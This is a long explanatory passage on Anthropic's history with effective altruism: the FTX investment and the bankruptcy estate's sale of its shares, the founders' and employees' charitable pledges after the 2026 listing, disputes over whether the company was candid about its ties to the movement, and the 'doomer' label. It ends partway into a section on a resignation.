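Anthropic's value rose so much after 2024 that the sale now looks like one of the costliest for a seller in the history of bankruptcy. Anthropic issued many new shares between the sale and its stock market listing, so applying the old 7.84% to its value at listing would give a figure that is far too high, at well over $100 billion.

HeadTopics put the stake at $35 billion just before the listing, after dilution, when investors expected Anthropic to be worth $1.4 trillion. That is 2.5% of the company, so dilution would have cut the estate's percentage by about two thirds. The funding history on Forge Global's *Anthropic stock* page supports this. In May 2026 Anthropic sold shares at $589.01 each, at a valuation of $965 billion, which implies about 1.64 billion shares in all. The estate's 44.5 million shares would have been 2.7% of the total, and the new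 shares sold at the listing would have lowered that percentage slightly.

Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 in November 2026. They opened at $111.50, which valued the company at about $2 trillion, and closed the first day at $97.17. A 2.5% stake would have been worth about $37 billion at the offer price, $50 billion at the opening price and $44 billion at the close. Minfin gives a similar estimate of $43.3 billion at the close, about 32 times what the estate received. It warns that this figure ignores dilution after 2024, but $43.3 billion is about 2.5% of Anthropic's value that day, so the estimate must already account for dilution. Minfin also warns, correctly, that limits on selling, taxes and the effect of selling so many shares could have reduced the estate's proceeds.

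The estate was right about dilution when it sold, but the company's value later rose about a hundredfold, which mattered much more. Still, Ray's job was to repay people who had lost their savings, and keeping the shares would have meant leaving more than a billion dollars of their money in a single start-up for another two years. Hardly anyone foresaw the rise. Professional investors would have bid more than $30 a share if they had expected anything like it, but the estate got about the same price in May and June as in March.

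The repayment plan that the court approved in October 2024 made $14.7 billion to $16.5 billion available, enough to pay most FTX customers at least 118% of their claims. This was better than most people had expected in 2022. The Anthropic shares supplied 8% or 9% of the money. But the percentage overstates how well customers did, because the plan valued each claim at prices on the date of the bankruptcy. A customer who had held bitcoin was repaid based on its dollar value in November 2022 and missed the later rise in its price.

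### Did FTX buy influence?

A stake as large as FTX's often brings influence. Bankman-Fried's side supplied 86% of the Series B round and at first owned more than an eighth of the company. Even without votes, an investor that large can get founders to listen, particularly if they may need more money from him soon. Bankman-Fried was also a prominent effective altruist who shared the founders' interest in AI safety.

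However, nobody has identified a decision that Anthropic made because FTX wanted it. If the shares carried no votes, Bankman-Fried had no formal way to force a decision. He also had little time, since FTX collapsed thirteen months after the first contract and before Anthropic had launched Claude. From then on the shares belonged to FTX's bankruptcy estate, which held them only to sell them.

FTX's $500 million surely changed Anthropic, because a company with $700 million can train much larger models than one with $200 million. But $500 million from any other investor would have had the same effect. The charge that FTX also influenced how the company behaved could be true, but there is almost no evidence for it.

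### Did Anthropic keep stolen money?

Bankman-Fried invested stolen customer deposits in start-ups, including Anthropic. Anthropic received about $500 million and did not return it in cash.

But Anthropic gave shares in exchange, and those shares went to the estate. The estate sold them for $1.34 billion, which benefited FTX's creditors. If Anthropic had instead returned the $500 million in November 2022 and cancelled the shares, the creditors would have been about $840 million worse off. This differs from keeping a stolen gift, which leaves the victims with nothing.

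The FTX estate filed around a dozen lawsuits to recover billions of dollars from people who had profited from FTX, according to ABI. One was against the original owners of FTX's European business, on the ground that Bankman-Fried had massively overpaid for it. The estate's Anthropic stake, by contrast, was worth far more than it had cost, and ABI notes that its rising value made the lawsuits less urgent.

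A broader objection remains, that the money was tainted whatever Anthropic gave in exchange. FTX's customers never agreed to invest in an AI company, yet they carried the risk of its failure, and Anthropic had the use of their money before it had a product to sell. The seven co-founders each now own shares that could be worth $20 billion or more, and the customers' deposits must have helped produce some of that wealth.

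How convincing this objection is depends on what we think an innocent recipient owes. If Anthropic owes the victims only the value of what it received, the shares more than covered it. If it owes them part of everything it later built with the money, the debt could be enormous, but so could the debts of every other business that put FTX's money to good use, and few people would apply that rule to FTX's landlord. The objection is more convincing as a reason for Anthropic's founders to be generous to FTX's victims than as a claim that they are holding stolen goods.

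Another version of the tainted money argument concerns who profits rather than where the money came from. In a 2025 memo about taking investment from the Gulf states, Dario Amodei wrote that "no bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on (CryptoRank). The FTX stake is easy to defend by that principle, because Bankman-Fried lost all of it. The bankruptcy sale is harder to defend, because Mubadala, which bought $500 million of the shares, belongs to an authoritarian government. If Mubadala kept every share, its stake was worth about $16 billion by the end of the first day's trading.

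### Was taking the money poor judgement?

Much of this charge relies on hindsight. In early 2022 Bankman-Fried looked like one of the richest young men in the world, with an estimated fortune of $24 billion before the collapse. A $500 million investment would have been about 2% of that, so its size did not suggest theft. Professional investors who invested in FTX at a $32 billion valuation also missed the fraud, and they had more reason to examine its accounts than a start-up receiving money from it.

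The paperwork contained one possible warning. The investor was an arm of Alameda, a trading firm, and not FTX, the exchange that had raised money from outsiders. A suspicious recipient might have asked where a trading firm got half a billion dollars to invest. Outsiders don't know whether Anthropic asked, or what answer it got. Bankman-Fried would presumably have lied, as he did to his customers, and trading firms can make a lot of money honestly.

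The connection with effective altruism may have made Anthropic's founders less likely to raise the question, because people tend to check less carefully when the other party shares their friends and ideals. This is a guess, and Bankman-Fried also deceived plenty of people who had no interest in effective altruism.

Even without hindsight, one can criticize Anthropic for relying so heavily on one man in a volatile industry. Crypto fortunes had vanished before, and Bankman-Fried could have gone broke even if he had been honest. The founders may have had no better offer, but if FTX had failed before the money arrived, Anthropic would have lost 86% of its second funding round.

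## The charitable pledges and the stock market listing

Effective altruists invested in Anthropic in 2021 and 2022. Since the company listed its shares in November 2026, attention has turned to the donations that may follow. The listing made the founders and many employees very rich, and they had already promised to give away much of their stock. Charities connected to effective altruism hope to receive some of it. Newspapers in several countries have reported that some signatories of the Giving What We Can pledge, including Dario Amodei, are now billionaires.

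Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 range it had given investors, and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to Canelakes' *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic shakes off post-IPO slump to surpass debut opening price* gives the total as $93.5 billion, which fits if the banks running the sale used the customary option to buy 15% more. The price later fell to $73.85 on 25 November, then closed at $121.04 on 3 December, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*. Nearly all the pledges are in shares, so their value has swung just as much.

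### The founders' 80%

Dario Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay on the risks of AI that he and his six co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their stakes in the company. He argued that people who get rich from AI have a responsibility to address its economic consequences, and warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", as Sataua recounts in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026). Singer thought we should give because other people need the money more, whereas Amodei was worried about what huge fortunes do to a country, so someone with no interest in effective altruism could make the same pledge for Amodei's reason.

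The seven founders held about 1.69 billion shares before the listing, so they have pledged about 1.35 billion. The pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the offer price and $164 billion at the close on 3 December. At that closing price, the founders would still have an average of nearly $6 billion each if they kept their pledges in full.

In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that don't legally bind anyone. The founders haven't settled how much they will give, when, or to whom. Lake (2026), in *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire*, warned British charities that the same is true of Clark, whose wealth he put at $23.3 billion. The prospectus wording shows that nobody could enforce the pledges, but it is poor evidence that the founders don't mean them. A company's lawyers would want to tell investors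 that a personal pledge isn't binding, however sincere it was.

The founders can't give away most of their stock yet. They agreed not to dispose of their shares for up to a year after the listing, though some can be released after about six months. Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold more than $280 million of shares to the underwriters the day after trading began. Each sale was between 1% and 2% of an average founder's holding, so it is weak evidence of what they will do with the rest.

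If the founders kept the promise, they would give up money but very little power. They control Anthropic's general shareholder votes through Founder LLC, and a founder can remain in the LLC by keeping 2% of the ordinary shares he or she held at the listing.

### Employees and the company's match

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme that matches the shares they pledge to charity. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by a longer-serving employee and one for each pledged by newer staff. The technology news site TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with about $53 billion. That is an average match of 2.3 to one, so roughly two thirds of the pledged stock must qualify for the higher rate.

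Many of these shares will go into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity. The donor puts in money or stock, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later recommends which working charities should receive grants. American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year but sets no such minimum for donor-advised funds, so the money can stay in them for years. Many employees also can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027.

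### The Public Benefit Fund

In October 2026, Anthropic announced the largest of its own commitments, putting 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The fund could make large donations to ordinary nonprofits or give money directly to "specific populations", and the company gave the example of people whose jobs AI affects (Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* quotes the announcement). Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's equity for political contributions or lobbying, according to The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*.

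Anthropic's board can choose to add another 2% of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline, which TechCrunch reported was the $83 offer price. On that baseline, the next addition could come at $124.50 a share, less than 3% above the close on 3 December. The extra shares would be worth about $42 billion at that price.

It is too early to call this a donation, because the fund that received the shares is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic hasn't said when the fund will start paying anything out. It has promised more details about who will govern the fund, but until it provides them, the people who direct Anthropic in effect direct the fund too.

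### What the promises are worth

On the day of the listing, TechCrunch estimated that Anthropic's charitable commitments could be worth $156 billion. It valued the fund's shares at about $95 each, then added the employees' pledges and the company's match. The table repeats this calculation at the lowest price since the listing and at the close on 3 December, and shows the founders' pledge separately because TechCrunch left it out.

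| Commitment | Shares (millions) | At $73.85 | At $95 | At $121.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 | $63bn | $80bn | $102bn |
| Employees' pledges | about 242 | $18bn | $23bn | $29bn |
| Company match | about 558 | $41bn | $53bn | $68bn |
| TechCrunch's total | about 1,647 | $122bn | $156bn | $199bn |
| Founders' pledge | about 1,352 | $100bn | $128bn | $164bn |

The total excluding the founders' pledges rose by more than $75 billion in eight days, although nobody had pledged more shares. At $199 billion, it is almost a third of the $617 billion Americans gave to charity in 2025, but Anthropic's people may take decades to give it away.

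Whatever stock employees have already moved into donor-advised funds is the most secure part of the total, because donors can't legally take it back. Shares that employees have pledged but still hold are less secure. Anthropic filed the written terms of its match with its prospectus, but the match depends on employees' gifts. Anthropic has transferred the fund's shares but still controls them. The founders' pledge is the largest single item and the least binding.

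Anthropic has said that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the "public good". The fund, the employees' pledges and the match come to a little under 10% of the company, and the founders' pledge adds another 8%. Anthropic can therefore get close to 20% only by counting the founders' pledge, which its prospectus describes as revocable.

### Where the money may go

The company's own gifts so far don't look much like effective altruism. In November it committed $50 million to Bay Area nonprofits, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter, the social service charity GLIDE and a firefighters' toy programme. These may be excellent causes, but GiveWell would be very unlikely to recommend toys for children in one of the world's richest regions over bednets. Anthropic has also committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million to Claude Corps,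 which places early-career workers at nonprofits. The host organisations get a $10,000 grant and free Claude credits (Fortune, 2026), so the scheme also introduces at least 400 organisations to Anthropic's product.

We know little about the founders' plans for giving. According to KSL, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that at least one of them would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children. That isn't a standard effective altruist cause.

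Employees are the most likely source of money for the movement. Takvim reports that some have invited charities to the company's San Francisco offices to help them plan their giving, and that their interests include animal welfare. Many know people at Coefficient Giving or at similar advisers such as Longview Philanthropy, which help wealthy donors choose projects in AI safety. Woo's *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* describes groups in neglected fields preparing for a windfall. These accounts are evidence of who is talking to whom, but nobody has published a breakdown of what employees have given or intend to give. Some will surely give to causes outside the movement, such as their old schools.

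Charities are spending money on the expectation anyway. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has built a supply chain for the cheap mobile phones recipients need to get their payments. In July Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected others to give much more to such work. Coefficient's founders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had moved their own Anthropic stake into a nonprofit the year before to avoid profiting from it personally. Peter Singer told the Associated Press that this was a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty.

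### The critics

Billy Atwell, a communications consultant writing for the conservative site Townhall, thinks the money will do harm because of the philosophy behind it. He objects to effective altruists trying to measure human wellbeing, and says that in 15 years as a nonprofit executive he never met a donor who gave based on utilitarian calculation. He also argues that effective altruism treats the rich as more valuable than the poor, since a billionaire can do more good than a machinist.

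That last argument confuses how much good someone can do with how much their own life matters. A surgeon can save more lives than a machinist, but it doesn't follow that we should save the surgeon first. MacAskill's definition counts everyone's wellbeing equally. Atwell's more basic complaint, that some moral questions aren't calculations, is a real disagreement with the movement. But it applies to Anthropic's money only if effective altruists direct it, which he says is likely for much of the founders' pledge. His prediction is a guess, because the founders haven't chosen any recipients.

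Other people worry about billionaires' philanthropy whatever philosophy guides it. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations and to shift philanthropy's centre to Silicon Valley. A company that paid cash to workers displaced by AI would be running something like a welfare programme, and voters couldn't remove the people in charge. The donors may also never give the money away. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, says that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he thinks the sense of urgency around AI may lead these donors to give faster.

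Effective altruists themselves have raised some of the most detailed worries. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who directs a biosecurity project, wrote on the movement's forum about how a large influx of Anthropic money would affect other donors. Suppose a charity has $2 million this year and expects $20 million next year. It will probably fund its best projects first, so an extra $100,000 does more good now than later. Kaufman said he would probably plan his own giving that way. The reasoning is sound if the money arrives, but if it doesn't, donors who gave early will have less left when the charity needs it most.

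Others on the forum fear that the money will limit what the movement is willing to say. One commenter predicted that donors from the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, says it is reasonable to suspect that little of the money will reach groups that want AI companies to stop building more powerful systems, such as PauseAI or Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

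### Is this Bankman-Fried again?

Sam Bankman-Fried's plan to get rich and donate the money was the best-known example of what effective altruists call "earning to give". He was member number 1,888 of Giving What We Can. His FTX Future Fund gave more than $160 million to effective altruist causes in 2022. When FTX collapsed, charities that had counted on the fund's promised grants did not receive them.

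Like Bankman-Fried, Anthropic's donors have almost all their wealth in one company, in an industry where valuations can halve quickly, and charities are again making plans around money they don't have. TechCrunch's figure of $156 billion is nearly a thousand times what the Future Fund gave. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to depend too heavily on one funder. Having 2,600 Anthropic employees who can make different decisions about where to give is an advantage that Bankman-Fried's charities lacked. But because these employees all hold Anthropic stock, a crash would hit them all on the same day, which makes them much less diversified than 2,600 donors with unrelated wealth.

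The wealth of Anthropic's employees comes from a very different source than Bankman-Fried's. He gave away money while his trading firm was using customers' deposits, and the bankruptcy estate could demand grants back from charities that had done nothing wrong. Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, and its employees received their shares as pay. Kaufman pointed out that if the share price fell by 90%, a charity that had already sold its donated shares would keep the cash. Charities would therefore be sensible to sell donated shares quickly and not to budget for gifts before they arrive.

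"Earning to give" is also a poor description of most of these donors. It meant taking a job for its salary, even a dull one, and doing good through donations. Many early Anthropic employees thought the work itself did good, and it also made them rich.

Some of the nonprofits that might review Anthropic's safety claims could come to depend on gifts from its employees. This problem was smaller with FTX, because Bankman-Fried's grants rarely went to people whose work was to judge cryptocurrency exchanges.

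## How Anthropic describes its relation to effective altruism

Most of Anthropic's ties to effective altruism are public, but its leaders say little about them, and some effective altruists have accused the company of playing them down. The accusation is hard to judge because the question "Are you an effective altruist?" can mean three different things. People identify with the movement if they call themselves effective altruists. They are affiliated with it if they have a connection that others can check, such as a job at one of its organisations or a place on the pledge list. They agree with it if they accept its ideas, whatever they call themselves. Often only some of these are true of a person. A maths teacher at a Catholic school, for example, may be affiliated with the Church without believing in God.

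### Before FTX collapsed

The founders' early statements about the movement were friendly. On a Future of Life Institute podcast in 2022, some months before FTX failed, Daniela Amodei called her brother "a very early GiveWell fan" and said his interest began in 2007 or 2008, when GiveWell was new. He also wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog.

The most direct statement predates Anthropic and comes from Daniela Amodei and Holden Karnofsky's 2017 wedding website. A user of the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, later quoted a line from it: "We are both excited about effective altruism". A definition much like MacAskill's followed, and the user thought that Amodei had probably written it herself. Others on the forum considered it unfair to quote a wedding page, and perhaps it was, but the passage still shows that she knew the movement well enough to define it for her guests. The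 couple expressed agreement with effective altruism without quite calling themselves members of the movement.

### The founders' later statements

In March 2025 Daniela Amodei told Wired, "I'm not the expert on effective altruism." She said she didn't identify with "that terminology" and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term". In the same article Amanda Askell said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic, but that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization or anything".

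The founders were still happy to talk about the ideas. Just a month later, at a Hertz Foundation discussion, Jared Kaplan told the story of his car ride with Dario Amodei, according to KSL. If the company had a policy of keeping quiet about effective altruism, it seems to have applied more to the name than to the beliefs.

Daniela Amodei gave a different answer in a later Time article. She compared herself to people who "overlap with a political ideology in some ways, but don't have a political affiliation".

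Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay is a good example of agreeing with effective altruism without naming it. According to NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*, he complained that many rich people in technology had come to see philanthropy as fraudulent or useless. He replied that the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the American government's programme against HIV, had saved tens of millions of lives in the developing world. Effective altruists would make the same argument, as would many people at the Gates Foundation.

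In June, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei what he, his sister and Karnofsky used to debate when they shared a house in 2016. According to the transcript of *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he replied that he had been a biologist then and had advised Open Philanthropy on which areas of global health and biological research looked promising. He brought up Open Philanthropy himself but didn't mention effective altruism, the movement it belonged to, and Chang hadn't asked about the movement by name.

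By October, Amodei had distanced himself from effective altruism outright. An AFP explainer, published in The Standard as *Effective Altruism*, begins by reporting that he "says he is not part of it". AFP was paraphrasing him, so it is unclear whether he meant that he had left or had never joined.

| Statement | Identifying | Affiliation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniela Amodei to Wired | Denies | Doesn't say | Doesn't say |
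| Amanda Askell to Wired | Accepts for some colleagues | Doesn't say | Seems to deny for the company as a whole |
| Daniela Amodei to Time | Doesn't say | Denies | Accepts in part |
| Dario Amodei, as AFP paraphrased him | Probably denies | Denies | Doesn't say |

Neither of the Amodeis denies agreeing with effective altruism. Their denials of affiliation are harder to assess because effective altruism, unlike a political party, has no membership roll. The closest equivalent is the Giving What We Can list, which includes three Anthropic founders. Daniela Amodei isn't one of them, so her comparison with politics fits her own case fairly well, but it fits her brother's less well, since he is still listed at number 43, as Madata.gr's *Η Anthropic, η «υπόσχεση του 10%» και ο Αποτελεσματικός Αλτρουισμός* points out.

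### The prospectus

Companies are more careful in a prospectus than in an interview, because investors can sue over what a prospectus leaves out. In September 2026, before Anthropic's prospectus was public, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* included a spoof of how the lawyers might describe the end of civilisation as a risk to shareholders.

In nearly 100 pages of risk factors, Anthropic says that sufficiently advanced AI systems "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society if not ...", and that it can give no assurance that its efforts to reduce such risks will succeed. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* reports these statements, along with 42 uses of the capitalised phrase "Company Purpose" in 318 pages, including one in a warning that the company may not achieve that purpose.

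The Los Angeles Times columnist was struck by how hard the company tried to warn investors that its work was dangerous. Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries about AI far more than most investors do, drew the opposite conclusion. He complained in thezvi that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, and that it downplayed the danger "quite a lot".

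Mowshowitz is closer to the truth, judging by what Anthropic's own chief executive believes. In the June interview, Amodei put the chance of civilisational collapse at 10% to 25%, though he argued that Anthropic's work lowers it. "Could pose" is very mild wording for odds like those. It also makes the danger depend on somebody being irresponsible, whereas people who fear misalignment think a careful developer could fail too. But Anthropic does concede in the filing that its own efforts may not work, which is more than most companies would write about such a risk.

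The passages on mission and risk that these two readers quote don't mention effective altruism. This is weak evidence of concealment, because people don't expect a prospectus to describe the founders' philosophical influences, and investors need to know what the company will do about AI risk more than which movement first worried about it.

### The charge on the EA Forum

Two days after the Wired article appeared, a pseudonymous member of the EA Forum published the best-known version of the complaint. The title used by burner2 (2025), in *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, borrows the phrase with which OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman. The argument goes roughly as follows:

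1. Anthropic has strong ties to effective altruism through its founders, staff, early investors and trustees.
2. Daniela Amodei and Askell suggested to Wired that there was little connection.
3. They knew about the ties.
4. It is dishonest to suggest that a connection is weak when you know that it is strong.
5. So Anthropic was not candid about the connection.
6. A company that is evasive about facts anyone can look up deserves less trust when the stakes are higher.

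The third premise is hard to doubt, though the post does not state it. The first premise was easy to defend at the time, when every member of the Long-Term Benefit Trust had links to effective altruism.

burner2 did not demand that anybody adopt the label, and wrote that it was perfectly fine for the Amodeis not to identify with the movement. The complaint was about the impression that the quotations gave. This makes the second premise the crux. Many users who replied agreed that the remarks were evasive or misleading, but a few defended them.

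The argument is weaker when it generalizes from two people to the company. burner2 inferred that Anthropic had made a communications decision to distance itself from the movement, but the evidence was two remarks in one article, too few to show the pattern that "consistently" implies. The unannounced hiring of Karnofsky that January might count as another instance, but a spokesperson confirmed it to Fortune (2025) when asked, and companies don't usually issue a press release for a new member of technical staff.

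Critics outside the movement make a cruder charge of concealment. After the Wall Street Journal profiled Askell in February 2026, Orlowski (2026), in *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots*, wrote that the reaction had exposed an influence that was "previously kept well hidden". But Askell mentioned her pledge on her own website, so the influence can't have been very well hidden. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, sorts Anthropic's newly rich staff into open effective altruists, those "hiding in plain sight" and those who are at least curious. Someone who honestly rejects the label would presumably be classed as hiding, so no denial could count in that person's favour.

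### Were the statements misleading?

Suppose an engineer at Anthropic signed the pledge in 2012. She still gives a tenth of her salary to charities that GiveWell recommends, and she tells people she is not an effective altruist. Is she being candid?

An engineer who doesn't call herself an effective altruist is being honest if she says so when asked about herself. The same reply would be just as true, but misleading, if she were asked whether her company has links to effective altruism. Defenders of Daniela Amodei's quotations in Wired point out that she, too, was describing herself, and she presumably knows what she identifies with. Even "not the expert" may be literally true of her, since, as one forum user observed, people don't become experts by marriage. But she wouldn't need to be an expert on effective altruism to know that her husband, Karnofsky, co-founded GiveWell. Wired didn't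 print its question, so we can't be sure whether she was asked about herself or about the company.

To the reporter's credit, the Wired article described several of the ties alongside the quotations, so readers probably weren't fooled, but that doesn't make the answers themselves more informative.

Another defence is that people leave movements. Dario Amodei's and Askell's pledges are more than a decade old. One defender noted that member number 46, three places below Amodei, says effective altruism got too stupid for him years ago. The engineer may have had a similar change of heart and kept her promise anyway, so an old signature is weak evidence of what someone calls herself today. It is still evidence of her past, and having left the movement would not excuse her if she spoke as though she hardly knew it. Daniela Amodei could have told Wired that she used to be enthusiastic about effective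 altruism and had since become less so, and most people would have understood.

The best reason for refusing the name "effective altruist" is that it now misleads. Many people who hear it think of Sam Bankman-Fried, and some readers of Orlowski will think of a robot cult. If the engineer accepted the label, her listeners might believe several false things about her. This is a reason to replace the label with facts, such as "I give a tenth of my pay to malaria charities, but I don't go to the meetings", which tell people more than a yes or a no.

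Others on the forum found this unsurprising. They said that executives of large companies talk like this, and that a business rarely gains by declaring allegiance to a movement, particularly one that included a famous fraudster. Events since then have strengthened the case for caution. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Trump's allies were campaigning against Amodei as the face of AI "doomerism". According to La Opinión's *Detrás del temor a la IA en Silicon Valley hay una filosofía* (2026), official Defense Department accounts spread the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". All of this happened after Wired's article came out, so it can explain what Dario Amodei said in October 2026 but not what his sister said eighteen months earlier, which was more likely due to FTX.

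The engineer could also be excused for declining, out of prudence, to discuss her donations with a reporter. The company's president has less excuse, because Anthropic asks the public to trust it with a technology it considers dangerous. And a cautious person has at least as much reason to say "no comment" as to give a half-answer. The half-answer failed even as public relations, since people on social media mocked it within days.

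So a mild version of burner2's fifth step is true of the Wired interview. The remarks may all have been true, but someone who read only them would have been badly misinformed. The sixth step is much weaker, because one awkward interview about a label is little evidence of how a company would behave if one of its models turned out to be dangerous.

Effective altruists also have a stake in this argument. Some wrote on the forum that the movement had supplied Anthropic with money and recruits and deserved acknowledgement, because otherwise people would stop supporting the institutions that produced them. This complaint is about gratitude, and it could be justified even if Anthropic's leaders had been completely candid.

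### What candour would have required

burner2 suggested a simple answer: "yes, many people at Anthropic are motivated by EA principles." Daniela Amodei could have added that her husband helped build the movement, that she once shared his enthusiasm for it, and that she no longer uses the name. Anthropic has responded to other criticism with specifics. When critics claimed that its models were uniquely politically biased, it cited findings from a conservative think tank and from Stanford.

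In her answer to Time, she conceded that her views overlap with the movement's and no longer suggested that the term is out of date. Forum users disagreed about how much this meant. One thought her tone had really changed, another saw the same position with better public relations, and a third guessed that ridicule had made the earlier line impossible to keep up. They could all be right. Whatever her motive, the new answer is more accurate, though it still leaves out her own past.

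Dario Amodei's statements don't show the same progress. In June he freely described his work for Open Philanthropy, but the October denial, at least as AFP reported it, doesn't mention the pledge or the advisory work. When the Los Angeles Times asked for comment on the prospectus that month, Anthropic declined, citing rules that restrict what a company may say while it is selling shares.

A forum user who claimed to work at Anthropic and to be an effective altruist called the company vastly more "EA-flavored" than almost any other large company, but vastly less so than an actual effective altruist organisation. The user also thought the Wired quotations were pretty misleading in isolation, and wouldn't have said them.

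## "Doomer": the label and the press coverage

Critics who call Anthropic's leaders effective altruists often call them doomers as well. Strictly, a doomer believes that AI will probably destroy humanity, but critics use the word for almost anyone who takes that danger seriously. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* describes the word catching on after a 2023 open letter in which Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others asked labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Some researchers in AI ethics objected that the letter focused on hypothetical threats and ignored how people were already misusing AI. "Doomer" gradually became the disparaging name for people who warned of extinction.

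### Four positions in one word

The label runs together four positions:

- Catastrophe is likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone.
- Catastrophe is possible, and worth a lot of effort to prevent. Most of the Americans in Politico's poll presumably agree.
- Companies should stop developing more powerful AI. PauseAI US campaigns for this.
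- Companies should develop it more slowly, so that safety work can keep up.

Two of these are predictions and two are policies, and a person's prediction doesn't determine which policy they support. Someone who gives extinction only a 5% chance might still want to stop, because a 5% chance of eight billion deaths is 400 million expected deaths. Someone who puts it at 60% might oppose a halt in America because they expect China to carry on. Critics who ignore these differences can treat evidence that someone holds the mildest view as proof that they hold the most extreme one.

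### Amodei's odds

In June 2026, Dario Amodei estimated a 10% to 25% chance of civilisational collapse. He is not a doomer by the strict definition, because he thinks collapse will probably not happen, though many people would still find those odds terrifying.

Amodei was less willing to give a figure in September, when Anderson Cooper of CNN asked him for one. He said he used to talk that way, but that a 10% chance makes the outcome sound like "a roll of the dice". According to Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?*, he preferred to think of a fork, with a very low chance of disaster if the industry takes the right path and a chance that could be higher than 10% if it takes the wrong one.

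Anyone with a view on how wisely the industry will choose between the two paths can still calculate a single number for the overall risk. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the industry takes the right path, where the risk is 2%, and a 20% chance that it takes the wrong one, where the risk is 40%. The overall risk is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 40%, or 9.6%. But Amodei is right that the total doesn't show what we can change. In this example, ensuring that the industry takes the right path would cut the risk from about 10% to 2%.

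Anthropic's chief executive had stopped quoting odds of collapse, which was convenient for a company two months away from selling shares. However, he had already objected in 2025 to the comparison with dice, so he didn't invent that argument to help the listing.

People can also arrive at odds like his without effective altruism. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. According to Fortune (2026), he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20% after concluding that general AI was much closer than he had thought.

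### The optimistic essay and the cautionary one

Amodei's long essays give a better idea of his views than one percentage can. "Machines of Loving Grace", from October 2024, describes how AI could cure diseases and improve billions of lives if the world handles it well. "The Adolescence of Technology", from January 2026, covers the bioterrorism, autocracy, upheaval in the job market and extreme concentrations of wealth that could follow if the same technology arrives before we are ready.

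Amodei also criticised "doomerism" in the January essay. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) reports that he thought it had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and often relied on exaggerated language. Reviewers didn't treat him as a doomer either. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Quartz was more sceptical, and remarked that Amodei was speaking from "a podium built out of venture capital".

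### "I get very angry"

Amodei gave his fullest reply to the label in a July 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. "I get very angry when people call me a doomer," he said, according to The Singju Post's (2025) transcript. His father died in 2006 after a long illness, and within three or four years the cure rate for that disease rose from 50% to roughly 95%. Amodei said the death helped turn him from physics to biology, and that he later moved to AI because biology seemed too complicated for human researchers to work out alone. He therefore thought he understood the harm delay can do better than people who cheer for acceleration on Twitter.

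This is a good answer to anyone who thinks he dislikes technology or doesn't care about its benefits, but it doesn't address the charge that he expects a catastrophe. Someone can badly want the cures and still think the AI that finds them will probably kill us.

Later in the interview, he made a more relevant argument. "There are doomers out there", he said, meaning people who claim to know that nobody can build powerful AI safely, and he called their arguments "gobbledygook". He accepted that AI has dangers, including to humanity as a whole, but saw no evidence that it was impossible to control. That puts him on the "possible and worth preventing" side. He was a bit unfair to the other side, because Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares argue that safety is far beyond current methods, not that it is logically impossible.

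Amodei also attacked his critics' motives, saying that people with $20 trillion of capital had "dollar signs in all of their eyes" when they opposed regulation. He may well be right, but in the same interview he complained about critics who made personal attacks on him.

### Coxon's resignation

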